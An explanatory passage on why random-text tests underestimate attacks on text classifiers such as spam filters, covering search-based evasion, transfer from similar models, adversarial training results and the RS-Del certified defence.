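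Testing with random text measures how often random additions cause a mistake, but an attacker needs only one that works. Suppose one random sentence in a thousand makes a filter miss a particular kind of spam. A test with 500 random sentences would find no failure about 61% of the time. A spammer who tries 1,000 sentences has a 63% chance of finding one that works, and can then reuse it on every similar message. A search guided by the filter's scores would probably need far fewer tries.

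The owner can make this harder by hiding the scores and limiting how many test messages one person can send. The weakness remains, however, and an attacker can still search on a similar model and transfer the result.

The same problem affects tests with chosen text, because they cover only the attacks the tester thought of. Adversarial training appeared to reduce the attack's success much more when Tamber and colleagues gave their search fewer variants and steps. RS-Del notes that, months before a 2018 machine-learning conference, researchers had defeated six of the nine defences in its accepted papers. RS-Del's own certificate assumes an attacker who knows the model and the source of its randomness and has unlimited computing power.
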